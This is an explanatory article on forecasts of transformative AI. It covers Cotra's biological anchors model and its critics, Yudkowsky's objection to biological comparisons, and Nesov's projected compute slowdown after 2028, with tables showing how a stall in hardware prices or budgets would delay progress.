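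A stall in the price of computing would push back the dates in Cotra's forecast far more than a stall in transistors alone. The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist argued that the whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law continues. By his reading, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 falls from almost 80% to 34% if computers never improve on those of 2020, and to 52% if they improve only 864-fold. A permanent stall therefore pushes the median past the end of the century. But the chance rises gradually, by roughly seven percentage points for each tenfold improvement, because the biological anchors cover such a wide range.

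*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecast with what followed. She came close on spending and on operations per dollar, the two quantities that a silicon slowdown would affect most directly. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year, mainly on the evidence of one paper about image recognition. They improved by about 200% a year. Cotra had said she spent the least time on this part. Effective computing, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

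This changes how much a hardware stall matters. Suppose effective computing must rise by twelve orders of magnitude and operations per dollar normally grow by 32% a year.

| Growth in effective computing | Years needed | Years needed if operations per dollar stall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6× a year, as expected in 2020 | 21.6 | 27.5 | 5.9 years |
| 10.7× a year, as observed | 11.7 | 13.2 | 1.5 years |

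The faster the other inputs grow, the less it matters that chips stop getting cheaper. The delay is probably longer than the table shows, because researchers need computing for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and because spending cannot keep growing so quickly. Still, the table helps to explain why AI forecasts moved earlier while transistor scaling slowed. With the observed growth rates, a later version of Cotra's model gives a date of about 2030.

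Cotra's own range of dates was also too narrow. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she gave a full probability distribution for the computing required, but used single guesses for future prices, spending and algorithms. If these had varied too, the model would have given more weight to both very early and very late dates.

### Yudkowsky's objection to biological comparisons

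The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this method of forecasting. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Graphs exist only for the first, and not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast, however accurate the graph is.

Yudkowsky's main example is Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted both a supercomputer with 10^13 operations per second and human-level AI by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in time, but human-level AI had not arrived by then. Yudkowsky also thought that engineers who understood intelligence could build it with less computing than the brain uses. Electronic circuits can carry out billions of sequential steps per second, while neurons can carry out a few hundred at most. If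 he was right, the number of operations the brain performs is a poor guide to how much computing a well-designed program needs.

Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did. According to *Biological Anchors*, he offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably discover better ones first.

Developments since then partly support both Cotra and Yudkowsky. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning by early 2026 and that progress had been smooth enough to measure in effective computing, as Cotra assumed. But her median now looks about twenty years too late because of faster progress in knowledge, which Yudkowsky said nobody could read from a hardware graph. His argument gives no way to calculate the effect of a hardware stall. It implies only that the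 effect could be small if knowledge keeps improving, since better methods need less hardware.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025), who writes on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect slower AI progress even if silicon keeps improving. He starts with the computers that train the largest models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips with a combined speed of 7.2 × 10^18 16-bit FLOP/s. Nesov expected a site in Abilene, Texas, to reach about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 2026, which would be growth of about 3.55 times a year.

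Better value for money contributes only a factor of 1.4 to that yearly growth. The rest comes from spending, which has to multiply by about 2.35 each year. On this path, a training system costs about $25 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion out of reach, unless AI had become hugely profitable by then. Once spending levels off, training systems get only 1.4 times faster each year. They would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold gain would take until about 2050.

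Nesov adds that developers will run short of natural text to train on at about the same time, so the second gain would also achieve less than the first.

Other forum members accepted the main idea but disputed the size and timing of the slowdown. One expected AI progress to lag computing because developers take time to learn how to use larger machines. If computing slowed sharply by 2029, this commenter thought, the effect on AI might not be obvious until 2031 or 2032. The same commenter thought prices could fall faster than usual as Nvidia's profit margins shrank. Nesov replied that removing those margins completely would save only 2.8 years out of 22.

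Another forecast started from the supply of chips instead of budgets. If factories produced 1.3 times as much silicon each year as the year before, and each square millimetre did 1.2 times as much work, computing would grow 1.56-fold a year. Nesov reached nearly the same rate by assuming that the budgets of the largest companies rise 10% a year, and moved his forecast date from 2050 to 2045.

A third objection points the other way. If spending on AI chips levels off, the money for improving them may too, and the 1.4 would shrink just as it became the only source of growth. Nesov used the trend as a starting point because it had outlasted many predictions about what would keep it going, but he did not claim it was sure to continue.

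| After 2028 | Growth per year | Second 2,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Flat budgets, prices improve as before | 1.4× | About 2050 |
| Budgets grow 10% a year, prices improve as before | 1.54× | About 2045 |
| Budgets grow 10% a year, prices improve half as fast (20%) | 1.32× | About 2055 |
| Flat budgets, and prices stall for ten years | 1×, then 1.4× | About 2060 |
| Budgets grow 10% a year, prices never improve again | 1.1× | About 2108 |

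A hardware stall matters far more here than it does while budgets are growing rapidly. In the last row, it lengthens the wait from less than 20 years to about 80. Silicon scaling could therefore seem almost irrelevant to AI for most of the 2020s and then become one of its main limits in the 2030s.

So far, growth has kept up with Nesov's forecast. Colossus 2, equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, is about a third faster than the system he expected for 2026. But in the discussion, Nesov thought 2-gigawatt sites were more likely in 2028 than the 5-gigawatt sites the trend requires, which he expected between 2029 and 2031.

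Nesov's more recent figures, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, show the same flattening in the size of AI models. He estimates that the hardware of 2025 allowed models with about 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. His estimates for later years are 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032, so the tenfold increases take one year, two years and four years. Growth would slow markedly but not stall, since it would still be 78% a year from 2028 to 2032.

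### Brain-scale hardware as a marker for AI

AI's progress by 2026 shows that the arrival of brain-scale hardware is a poor predictor of when AI will match people. Supercomputers passed Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, but no AI at the time could do most of what a person can. Since 2022, a single H100 has matched that speed at 16-bit precision. If this much computing is enough to run a human-level program, as Carlsmith thought more likely than not, then people had fast enough hardware all those years but lacked the program.

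Counting the operations used in training does not establish the date either. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 operations in 30 years. Training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 2 × 10^25, some 20 times as many, yet it was still far worse than people at long tasks. Training GPT-6 Astra in 2026 took about a thousand times as many operations as the brain does in 30 years. If 10^15 is the right figure for the brain, current methods evidently produce much less learning per operation than a brain does.

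Yet AI has become capable with models that look small beside a brain, and without anyone having to simulate a brain or wait for a computer that could. Nesov estimates that the largest models of September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, probably have 10 to 20 trillion parameters, while a human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. The comparison is loose because a parameter is not a synapse. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reported early in 2026 that AI systems could already do tasks that take people hours, and in November the evaluator METR found that the best public models completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

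The marker works better for brain emulation, because any slowdown in silicon directly delays a machine fast enough to run it. Brain emulation and human-level AI now depend on chips to very different degrees, though some forecasts treat them as one event with one date set by hardware.
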